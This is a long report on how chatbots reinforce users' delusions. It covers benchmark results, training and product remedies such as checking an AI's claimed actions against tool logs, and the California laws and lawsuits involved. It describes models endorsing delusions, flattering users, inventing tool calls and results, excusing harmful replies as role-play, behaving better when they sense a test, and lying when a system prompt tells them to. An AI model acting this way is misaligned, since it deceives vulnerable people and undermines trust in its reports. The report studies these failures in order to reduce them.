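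The researchers also compared their October 2025 results with tests that the makers of Spiral-Bench, an earlier benchmark, ran in August using the same API, model name and 14 openings. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, it showed more good than bad, by a similar margin. OpenAI had apparently changed the model without changing its name, so a score for "GPT-5" may not apply to the version people used two months earlier.

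One exchange shows that a good grade doesn't establish that a user got help. GPT-5 kept urging the simulated user to get help, and the user eventually reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still typing. GPT-5 responded warmly at each stage, though it had no way to check whether any of this was happening. Encouraging someone to accept help would earn a good grade, but an actual user could have sent the same messages without leaving home.

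### Distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina and colleagues ran a much larger test of 4,200 conversations, each 16 turns long. A language model scored the replies using scales from *The Psychogenic Machine*. Its scores for whether a reply confirmed a delusion matched those of human graders fairly well.

When the user was deluded, fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above zero for confirming the delusion. The rate was 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models. For all six models, the rate was below 6% when the same users were distressed but not deluded. Since only the delusion differed, this is strong evidence that it caused the failures. General tests of how chatbots handle distress would have missed them.

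The two safest models also directed users to help early. Under the main schedule, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this for 67% of deluded users as soon as they showed mild distress, and for nearly all of them by the eighth turn. Two of the small models, OLMo 3 and Qwen3, almost never directed users to help.

When an open model comforted a deluded user, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or helped with something harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 was safe but more dismissive of the user's feelings than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.71 for dismissiveness against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2. Human graders often disagreed about what counts as dismissive, so the size of that gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, it could matter because a user who feels dismissed can switch to another chatbot.

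### New replies to real messages

Invented users may not write like people in a real spiral. Moore and colleagues avoided this problem in DelusionEval by having current models write new replies to real users' messages, mostly in excerpts about 20 messages long. After each new reply, the researchers put the original chatbot's reply back before moving to the user's next message, so every model was tested on the same conversations. The test contains 589 different excerpts from 18 people's chats, and GPT-5.1 scored the replies using 16 of the labels from the log study.

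For four of the labels, the table shows the share of replies that matched. Each column uses excerpts that the researchers picked because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its abilities | Claimed sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 5.1% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
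| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 36.9% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, new replies | 36.7% | 36.9% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
| Original chatbots' replies | 85.4% | 86.0% | 81.1% | 28.0% |

The researchers chose some of the worst parts of conversations that had already gone wrong, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, but they are useful for comparing models. Grok 4.20 misrepresented its abilities about 13 times as often as GPT-5.4 in response to the same messages, a difference too large to be explained by what the users wrote.

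The ability label has the same flaws here as in the log study. In the paper's example of a match, Grok tells a user who is reading a novel that it is sitting with them in the lamplight, then adds that it is there "in my mind". A reader could easily take that as affection or fiction. A claim to have read a company's meeting logs would also match, and the published score doesn't separate these two kinds of claim.

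GPT-4o produced most of the original replies, yet it did much better when the researchers ran it again. A model's replies vary by chance, so if researchers select its worst ones and ask again, the new ones will usually be better. But stored memories or hidden product instructions may also have made ChatGPT behave worse in the original conversations, and the rerun left these out. Moore's team warns that the test may therefore understate the problem in some real products.

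Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 32.3% across the four labels for delusional content, GPT-4o about 50% and GPT-5.4 15.6%. The models' ranking also varied by behaviour. In excerpts involving violence, GPT-5.4 discouraged it in 51.0% of replies, Grok 4.20 in 20.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 16.0%, although Claude was much less likely than Grok to endorse a delusion. The violence figures come from just 20 excerpts and four people.

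With a longer history, GPT-5.4 also responded less safely to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts. It failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies with the short excerpts and in 41.1% when 350 earlier messages came first. A longer history can also make a model safer, so a company that tests only short conversations could miss a change in either direction.

### How would an invented check score?

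Suppose a woman mistakenly believes that a black SUV is following her, and she tells three chatbots, none of which has access to a vehicle register. The first answers, "You're right, they're following you." The second answers, "I ran the plate, and it belongs to a surveillance firm." The third answers, "I ran the plate, and it belongs to a local dentist, so you're safe."

On the scale from *The Psychogenic Machine*, the first two replies would both score 2, because agreeing with a delusion and elaborating on it get the same score. But the second reply gives her what looks like independent proof and a company to confront. The third would probably score 0, the safest score, even though it reports a check that never happened. If somebody really was following her, the third reply could be the most dangerous of the three.

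Chatbots have given users false reassurances of this kind. Gemini told Lee that a diagnostic had come back negative, though it had not run one. ChatGPT falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation. By then it was no longer defending his mathematics, so a score for delusions alone would have shown little wrong.

| Test | Beliefs covered | Where an invented threat or check would count |
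|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Romantic, grandiose and referential | With ordinary agreement, if it supports the delusion |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Lee's simulated reality and related beliefs | As adding to the delusion, if it supports it |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Conspiracies, mania, psychosis and pseudoscience | With treating a delusion as true, in one category |
| Aquilina and colleagues | Dependence on AI, sentient AI and spiritual missions | With ordinary agreement, if it supports the delusion |
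| Moore and colleagues, DelusionEval | Whatever the 18 people discussed | Partly under misrepresented abilities, mixed with role-play |

None of the five gives a separate score for false claims of surveillance. Aquilina's team left out persecutory delusions, so even the excellent results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 can't show how those models would answer someone who thinks people are following him. Hourican, Soelberg and Gavalas all came to hold similar beliefs.

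The tests of tool use have the opposite gap. Gurram's comparison of models' reports with the logs is the right way to catch a model claiming a check it never made, but none of the calendar and weather tasks involved a frightened user. Nor can the risk to someone like Gavalas be calculated by multiplying the rate of invented results by the rate of agreement with delusions, because a model may be more likely to invent a check when the conversation already reads like a thriller.

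Measuring that risk would require a test that combines the two methods. It would need a worried user, a complete record of tool calls, and a scorer who checks each claimed action against the record. The scorer would have to count made-up claims as failures, even when they reassure the user.

### People who spiralled on the better models

The Human Line Project objects that people have also spiralled while using models that score well. Brisson has said that some of the people who contacted the group were using newer models. The log study offers some support, since one of its 19 participants had used mainly GPT-5, which ranked second of eight models in *The Psychogenic Machine*.

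The benchmark results are compatible with this objection, because a low rate per reply can add up over a long conversation. If a model endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of its replies, as GPT-5.4 did in DelusionEval, and each reply were independent, the chance of at least one endorsement in 100 replies would be 1 − 0.988¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. Real replies aren't independent, since one endorsement makes another more likely, and most conversations are much safer than the excerpts in that test. But people in a delusional spiral may exchange thousands of messages, and one convincing reply at a bad moment may be enough to cause harm.

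The models that did best on DelusionEval also had lapses. GPT-5.4 told a user, "You made me feel what it means to be the one who is reset." A Claude Opus model, asked to be optimistic, valued a user's inventions very highly. It said one of them had broken RSA, a widely used form of encryption, and suggested licensing it to nation states. ChatGPT had told Brooks something very similar.

The better models may still be safer. A model with a hundred times as many users as its rival would produce ten times as many cases even if it were ten times safer per user. To compare real-world risk, the Human Line Project would need to know which model each person had used and how many people were using that model at the time. Companies have the user numbers, but a name like "GPT-5" may cover several versions that behave differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also all released newer models since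 these tests.

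## Which changes to models and products reduce the problem?

Companies can change how they train a model or change the product around it. The evidence is stronger for changes to training, although most of it comes from the companies themselves and is based on counts of bad replies, not of people harmed.

### Rewarding "I can't check that"

Right-or-wrong grading teaches a model to guess, so the natural remedy is to reward it for admitting that it can't do something. OpenAI tried this with the reasoning version of GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model, describes giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible. OpenAI disabled tools such as the web browser, made them return errors, or removed an image or something else that the question depended on. It then rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. In the number plate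 example, such training would favour "I have no way to look up a registration" over an invented owner.

OpenAI then compared the model with o3, which had once claimed to have run code on a laptop. The table shows the share of replies counted as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle the model can't remove | 47% | 17% |
| Question that needs a broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
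| Question about a chart, with the image missing | 87% | 9% |

These are big improvements, but the tests closely resembled the training, which also used broken tools and missing inputs. OpenAI also ran a public benchmark of unanswerable questions. GPT-5 declined to answer in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The smaller gain suggests that the model learned to admit certain obstacles better than it learned to recognise when it doesn't know something in general.

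OpenAI also used an automatic monitor to read the models' private reasoning in a sample representative of real conversations. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's. Some of the flagged deception was minor, and the monitor makes mistakes, but this drop is more convincing than one in tests built to resemble the training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification and background work. On coding tasks chosen to provoke such claims, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made them four times as often as Astra. When a task needed a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. A tenfold difference could mean 50% against 5% or 1% against 0.1%, so the ratio doesn't show how often Astra still fails. GPT-6 Luna, a less capable model in the same family, improved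 only about threefold on the search test.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are in a test. In a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it thought it was in a test in 8.83% of tasks, compared with 0.75% in the original work that the simulation copied.

Anthropic runs similar tests, in which the user asks for a tool the model doesn't have or refers to an attachment that isn't there. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, 35.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies to the missing-tool prompts contained no hallucination, compared with 26.0% for the newer Opus 4.6 and 84.8% for Mythos Preview. The older models often wrote out fake tool calls and fake results. Mythos Preview told the user that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5%, so it still hallucinated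 in about one reply in ten.

Opus 4.5 was one of the two safe models in the tests with Lee, the invented user who thought reality was a simulation, but it hallucinated in nearly two-thirds of its replies when a tool was missing. GPT-5's reasoning version was much more honest than o3 about broken tools, but Microsoft's testers found that it could do better at detecting and responding to distress. A company therefore can't assume that training a model to fix one of these problems will fix the other.

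Honesty can also decline from one model to the next. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than its recent models. It was more likely to lie when instructed to by some system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. This is a concern for companion chatbots because a developer could instruct one to insist that it is a real woman.

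### Comparing the claim with the log

A product could also catch a false check after the model has written it. The application already has a record of every tool call, so software can compare the reply with that record before the user sees it. With the number plate, the process would go like this:

1. The model writes, "I ran the plate, and it belongs to a hire company."
2. A checking program picks out the claim that a lookup took place.
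3. It searches the log for a call to a vehicle register with this plate number, and for a result that names a hire company.
4. If it finds neither, it holds the reply back and has the model write another, such as "I can read the plate, but I can't look up the owner."

A milder version leaves the reply unchanged and adds a line underneath: "No lookups ran for this answer." The application has to generate that line from the log, because a model that makes up tool calls could also make up the notice.

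In Gurram's tests of tool use, an automatic comparison with the logs caught invented results that most of the human graders had passed. This is good evidence that software can detect falsely claimed checks, but it doesn't show whether blocking or labeling those claims makes users less likely to believe a story.

The comparison has to cover more than whether a tool ran. OpenAI lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours of GPT-5.1 Thinking. The name suggests that the model made a real tool call that did nothing to support its answer. A checker that only confirmed that a tool ran would pass such a reply.

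Chatbots make many dangerous claims without saying they have checked anything. The checker could have stopped Ani from telling Hourican that it had read xAI's meeting logs, but not from telling him that people were coming to kill him. It might also let through the bare statement "That car belongs to a surveillance firm", and the user could easily assume the chatbot had looked this up. OpenAI now runs automatic monitoring for misbehaviour on all of Astra's tool-using work for customers, but a conversation about a number plate may involve no tools, so that kind of monitoring might not cover it.

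Blocking would also spoil some fiction, such as a story in which a detective looks up a license plate. Exempting fiction is risky because a chatbot can mistake delusions for fiction, as Grok did when it treated Lee's as role-play without asking him. A line of small print under the scene seems a better compromise, since it would barely disrupt the novelist's work. It would help someone less if they already believe the story, because they might explain the notice away, as Gavalas apparently did when the door code didn't work.

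### Misleading someone with true statements

Even if the checker worked perfectly and the model never said anything false, the woman who thinks a black SUV is following her could read that investigators sometimes use hire cars, that a hire car is hard to trace to its driver, and that some people who feel followed are right. The reply would be true, but it would leave out that the driver is far more likely to be a tourist. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot that stated only true facts, but chose them to please the user, still caused delusional spirals.

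A company therefore also has to change how the model responds to people. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's default version. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

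These trials were A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product over the same period. They are some of the best evidence for any remedy because a change in the news or the user base would affect both groups. But OpenAI chose the definition of sycophancy, and Kirgis and colleagues later found nearly one instance per reply when they tested GPT-5 on the ChatGPT website. A score that mainly detects flattery could also miss the reply about hire cars, which doesn't flatter the user.

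Some users don't want a less agreeable chatbot. When OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with a less sycophantic model, users objected so strongly that the company restored the old one for paying subscribers, according to the investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center. Some users held a funeral for GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026. Users this attached to a model may move to a rival that still agrees with them, so an improvement at one company can protect fewer people than one would estimate from that company's own figures.

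### Training for distress and delusion

By September 2025 OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025). On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that the company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies, checked them with outside experts and trained the model to follow them. More than 170 clinicians helped, some by rating the model's replies and others by writing ideal ones.

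In one of the company's examples, a user writes that aircraft are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model's reply acknowledges his fear, states that no aircraft can steal or insert thoughts, and suggests a calming exercise and talking to a doctor, friend or relative. It doesn't deny that he saw something odd in the sky or claim to have checked. A similar reply might have helped Hourican, because a real drone was hovering over his house and denying it would have been wrong.

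OpenAI reported three kinds of result.

| Type of conversation | Fall in bad replies, real use | Fall in bad replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Good replies in an automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

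The automated test shows the largest improvement. For psychosis and mania, bad replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while clinicians found a drop of only 39%. These figures don't conflict, because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians' ratings are a better guide to a reply's quality, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The figures for real use depend on OpenAI's own detector and definition of a bad reply.

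Outside tests also point to improvement. DelusionEval, which OpenAI and Google programmes helped fund, replayed real users' messages and found that GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 still did worse as the conversation history grew, although OpenAI had reported in October more than 95% reliability in difficult long conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI also planned to have a reasoning model handle conversations that showed acute distress, because the company had found that such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The benefit for delusions is less clear. When Moore and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to reason harder, its rate of delusional content fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. More reasoning also doesn't help much if the model uses it to justify a harmful reply. Moore and colleagues found that Qwen3.5, an open model, often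 excused such replies in its reasoning as creative writing or role-play. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the story.

OpenAI's newer tests use a simulated user who reacts to each reply, and they check for failures throughout the conversation instead of only at the end. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. A system prompt can be changed quickly, but the change doesn't affect other companies' apps that use the same model with their own prompts. OpenAI also changed its system prompt after its sycophantic update, and says that system prompts have less effect than further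 training.

### Extra instructions and selective memory

Aquilina and colleagues tested whether extra instructions could improve models that respond badly to deluded users. They had four open models take an additional step before each reply, such as judging how distressed the user was.

Having the models judge users' distress multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36 when users were distressed but not deluded. For deluded users, this multiplier was 2.69 times as large, or about 0.97, so almost all of the benefit disappeared. The models could detect that these users were suffering but still helped with the harmful plan.

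Only one approach significantly reduced how often the models confirmed delusions. The model first judged whether the user was deluded, then wrote itself advice on how to reply. Some models made this judgment poorly. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users who were only distressed, and OLMo 3 missed 80% of delusional messages. False alarms can also do harm, because a grieving person may stop confiding in a chatbot that treats grief as delusion. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so well without these steps that the researchers saw no meaningful gain from adding them.

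Developers can also limit how much of the earlier conversation the model reads. In tests, a longer history made some models less safe and others safer. Deleting the history removes the chatbot's earlier false claims, along with earlier warning signs from the user. Moore's team didn't test the memories that some products carry from one conversation to the next, so we can't tell from its results what switching those off would do.

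What a model remembers may matter more than how much it remembers. When Aquilina's team had models summarise the conversation before replying, the odds that they directed the user to help fell by 39%. The researchers suspect this happened because the summary repeated the delusion. OpenAI has tried a narrower kind of summary. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious danger, which the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant. If a user writes about suicide on Monday and asks an ambiguous question on Thursday, the model can use the note to connect the two.

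In difficult tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe replies improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which would leave 40% of replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10% unsafe.

The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they contain some errors. A note could wrongly record a crime writer's research as violent intent and make later replies needlessly wary. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats, but such a mistake is least likely there. The notes also don't yet cover delusions, so they might have recorded Gavalas's talk of suicide but not his belief that a robot was arriving by air.

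### Reminders, breaks and role-play

The simplest product change is to remind people that they are talking to software. In the known cases, reminders did little. Gemini tried at least 12 times to return Gavalas to reality, and Wongbandue set off for New York even though "AI" appeared under Big sis Billie's name. When Jim, the English sign-maker, told Grok that he had been sectioned, its reply included a note that it was "not a doctor or a lawyer", but he opened a new chat and carried on. However, these cases come from news reports and lawsuits, which would not include people who read a reminder and logged off.

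A reminder that the chatbot is an AI can also be useless because the user already knows, as Gavalas did with Xia. It could even hurt a lonely user who takes it as a rejection. The chatbot would help more by withdrawing the claim that the user is about to act on, but it also has to stick to the correction. ChatGPT told Micky Small that the meeting on the beach wasn't real, then resumed the story of her soulmate.

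OpenAI has added prompts to take a break during long sessions, but has not published a figure for their effect. Breaks might help because sleep loss came before or during several of the psychotic episodes. A break would also give the user a chance to ask someone else. But a person who thinks killers are coming is unlikely to take a break because a chatbot suggests it, particularly if the same chatbot has just told him to act now.

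Companies can restrict role-play. OpenAI trains Astra not to take part in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18. ChatGPT also has a setting that makes it more cautious about sexual, romantic or violent role-play, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*. Neither measure is aimed at someone like Wongbandue, a 76-year-old who never asked for role-play and was talking to a character Meta designed.

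Banning romantic characters would take them away from many adults who enjoy them and know they aren't real. A narrower rule would stop characters from claiming to be human and from inviting the user to a real place at a specific time. Love stories don't need real addresses, so this rule would restrict fiction very little. It would have applied directly to the cases of Wongbandue, Small and Gavalas, whose chatbots all sent them to real places.

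### Referrals, reviewers and alerts

Crisis referrals are easy to count, and newer models make more of them, but a referral only helps if the person uses it. Helpline messages are also designed for acute crises, according to the investigation on the Pulitzer Center site, whereas Pollak's research suggests that the danger builds up over a long conversation in which no single message looks like an emergency. Brooks was excited about mathematics for most of his long exchange with ChatGPT, so a suicide hotline number would have made no sense to him.

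A company can also alert someone the user knows, as OpenAI began offering to do for adults in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). The user nominates an adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious risk, ChatGPT encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and warns that OpenAI may do so too. A small trained team then reviews the case and aims to finish within an hour. If the team agrees that the risk is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm has come up and asking them to check in. The message includes no part of the conversation.

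The reviewers are necessary because even a fairly accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, or 500 in every million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In every million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so about 96% of its alerts would be false. Human review would keep thousands of relatives from getting a frightening message for no reason, but it means that strangers read many private conversations that turn out to be harmless. OpenAI's real detector may be far more accurate, but this trade-off would remain because such messages are so rare.

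The alert works only for people who set it up before they need it. Gavalas's father would have been an obvious trusted contact, but Gemini allegedly told Gavalas that his father was a foreign agent. A ChatGPT user can remove a trusted contact at any time. A warning that the company may contact someone could also frighten a user who already thinks the company is watching him. And because the feature covers only self-harm, it would not have alerted anyone when Hourican picked up the hammer.

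Human review protects users only if someone acts on it. Google's systems allegedly flagged Gavalas's messages 38 times without anyone restricting his account. Outsiders could at least hold OpenAI to its one-hour target, but its announcement gives no data on how often the team meets the target or what happens to users after an alert.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong their evidence is, which isn't the same as how much good they could do.

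| Remedy | Type of evidence | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against sycophancy | Field data from A/B tests | 69–75% fewer sycophantic replies | OpenAI's own definition |
| Training for distress and delusion | Field data, with support from outside tests | 65–80% fewer bad replies | OpenAI's own detector and standard |
| Training for honesty about actions | Field data and controlled tests | Replies flagged as deceptive fell from 4.8% to 2.1% | Not tested on frightened users |
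| Notes about earlier danger | Controlled tests | 39–52% improvement across conversations | Leaves out delusions |
| Shorter conversation history | Controlled tests with conflicting results | Helps some models and harms others | May erase warning signs |
| Judging delusion before replying | Simulation | Open models confirmed fewer delusions | Many false alarms and misses |
| Comparing claims with the log | Argument, plus a test of detection | Software finds false checks that people miss | Effect on users unknown |
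| Alerts to a trusted contact | Argument | None reported | Opt-in, and only for self-harm |
| Limits on role-play | Argument | None reported | Can spoil harmless fiction |
| Reminders and break prompts | Argument and single cases | Failed in several known cases | Successes would go unseen |

Training against sycophancy comes first because its A/B tests compared two models over the same period, whereas OpenAI's October figures compare an earlier period with a later one, when users may also have been writing about different things. Honesty training is third because its field data cover many kinds of deception, not just false checks.

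Comparing a chatbot's claims with the software's log ranks low, but it is the only remedy here that checks whether the software did what the chatbot claimed. It wouldn't depend on the model recognising a delusion or on the user following a warning. The companies already have the logs, so they could try this in their own A/B test.

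## What must companies do, and who answers for the harm?

California has had a law specifically for companion chatbots since 2026. It requires companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human and to have a plan for users who talk about suicide. It doesn't prohibit a chatbot from claiming that it has looked up a number plate or that killers are outside. People seeking compensation for harm from such claims mostly have to rely on older law about defective products, carelessness and deceptive business practices. Courts have only begun to decide how that law applies to chatbots.

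### California's companion chatbot law

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, became law eleven days after Gavalas died and took effect in 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, for example by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service, as well as some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

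If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must display a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial. The company must also maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and it must publish the details. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the user that they are talking to AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content.

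From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. That figure will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more users in danger or more false alarms.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If every conversation without a notice counts, a user who had 200 of them could claim $200,000, but if the missing notice counts only once, the minimum is $1,000. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because the damages could be significant.

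The table applies the two main duties to four earlier cases, as if the law had covered them.

| Case | Notice that the chatbot isn't human | Crisis protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Gavalas | Probably not required, since Xia claimed to be a conscious AI | Applies once he wrote about suicide |
| Thongbue Wongbandue | Probably required, though Meta could point to its "AI" label | Doesn't apply |
| Adam Hourican | Probably not required, since Ani claimed to be a conscious AI | Doesn't cover a fear of being killed |
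| Allan Brooks | Probably not required, since ChatGPT didn't pose as a person | Applies only if he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts |

Even in Wongbandue's case, the law might not have helped much. Its test is whether a reasonable person would be misled, and a confused man may need a plainer notice than a reasonable person does. The law's text also does not forbid a chatbot to contradict the notice, so Big sis Billie could have carried a clear label and still written that it was real.

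A lawsuit from November 2026 could test how far the law reaches. A couple in North Carolina allege that Gemini convinced their 13-year-old daughter, whom they call Emma, that she had several major psychological disorders, and then helped her plan a suicide attempt. Yildirim's *Lawsuit Claims Student's Google AI Use Turned Into 'Life-Threatening Obsession'* (2026) reports that her only access to Gemini was through a Chromebook her school required her to use. The family's lawyers say in the EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) that her father intervened in time. The couple's claims include one under SB 243.

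The definition of a companion chatbot depends on what a system can do, not on how the company markets it. Google could still argue that an AI feature in a search engine doesn't qualify, but Emma was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini. Her school account should also make it easier to show that Google knew she was a minor. Her living outside California is a harder problem, because the law applies to companies that serve users in the state but doesn't specify whether an injured person who lives elsewhere can sue. Google says it is reviewing the claims and that its systems show hotline information when a query suggests a crisis, while the parents say its products never triggered an alert. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

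### Does any law cover a false check?

Another California law, Assembly Bill 489, has also been in force since 2026. It prohibits AI products from implying that a licensed person is providing their health advice or assessments, and state licensing boards can enforce it. It would be directly relevant to the "therapist" characters on Meta's platforms that made up licence numbers, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot posing as a spy or a security analyst.

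Neither California law addresses a chatbot's false claims that it has checked something or that the user is being watched. New York and Maine also have chatbot laws, but as Horwitz describes them, they too are about disclosing that the chatbot isn't a person. New York requires this disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. A chatbot could make all these disclosures and still falsely tell a user that it has run the plate of a car that's following them.

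General laws against deceptive business practices are more promising, because they cover false statements about what a product does. "I ran the plate" is such a statement, even though the product generated it and no advertising department approved it. A Florida case gives this approach some support. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged, among other things, that a chatbot had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including the one under Florida's deceptive practices law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The ruling didn't decide whether the practices were deceptive.

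State attorneys general can bring consumer protection cases, generally without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "delusional" outputs. The letter creates no legal duty, but companies that received it will find it harder to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### What Meta's own rules allowed

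Where no law applies, the company decides what its chatbot may tell people. Horwitz saw a Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who trained the company's chatbots. In one example, a chatbot told someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer by poking the stomach with healing crystals. The document described this as obviously wrong but acceptable "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It did not restrict chatbots from telling users that they were real people or from proposing to meet them.

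The document also allowed romantic role-play with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them in August 2025, and a spokesman called them erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. The company was still revising the standards at that point, but it hadn't changed the provisions that allowed false information or romantic role-play with adults.

Meta had some reason not to require accuracy, since no company can promise that a language model will never be wrong. But it could have stopped its chatbots from claiming to be human, which wouldn't have required any promise about medicine or history. Wongbandue's daughter, Julie, told Horwitz that her father would probably have been deterred if Big sis Billie hadn't said it was real. That is her opinion, and he might have gone anyway. A document like Meta's could still be valuable evidence in a negligence case, because it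 shows what the company considered forbidding and what it left out.

### *Gavalas v. Google*

Joel Gavalas sued Google in federal court in San Jose in March 2026. His claims include faulty design, negligence and wrongful death, according to the ABA Journal. Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that he wants damages, including punitive damages, and a court order requiring Google to add safety features around suicide.

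To win the design claim, he would have to show that Gemini was unreasonably dangerous as Google built it. For negligence, he would have to prove that Google failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused harm the company could have foreseen. A wrongful-death claim lets a family recover damages when someone's fault caused a relative's death.

Product liability can also include failure to warn, which Emma's parents plead as a separate claim. This claim suits false checks quite well, because the usual notice that AI can make mistakes warns users about wrong answers but not about a chatbot claiming to have looked something up when it hasn't.

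In May 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the case, and it later filed a reply supporting that request. The judge had not ruled when Peter Beck covered the motion for the newsletter Court Watch, and no report of a ruling had appeared by early December.

#### Product or speech?

Google argues that the family's complaint is about what Gemini wrote, not how Google designed it. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), the company says that product liability claims based on output have consistently failed because courts have wanted to avoid the "difficult" First Amendment questions raised by applying law made for tangible goods to ideas. Google also contends that product liability doesn't suit a chatbot's changing replies, and that the father has no basis for his claims under California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Product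 Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

An older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), helps explain the dispute. Two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, so the publisher wasn't liable. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as tools, like a compass.

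Gemini's love story resembles the book. Its report of a number plate lookup is closer to the chart, because the user relies on it as they would on an instrument reading. If courts accept that comparison, product liability may cover false reports of checks more easily than the romance. The family could also point to design choices that don't depend on any particular sentence, such as letting Gemini report lookups without comparing those reports with its own log.

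In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that early stage. That leaves the question open, and a Florida trial judge's ruling doesn't bind a court in California. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, calls her First Amendment analysis cursory in a piece titled *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

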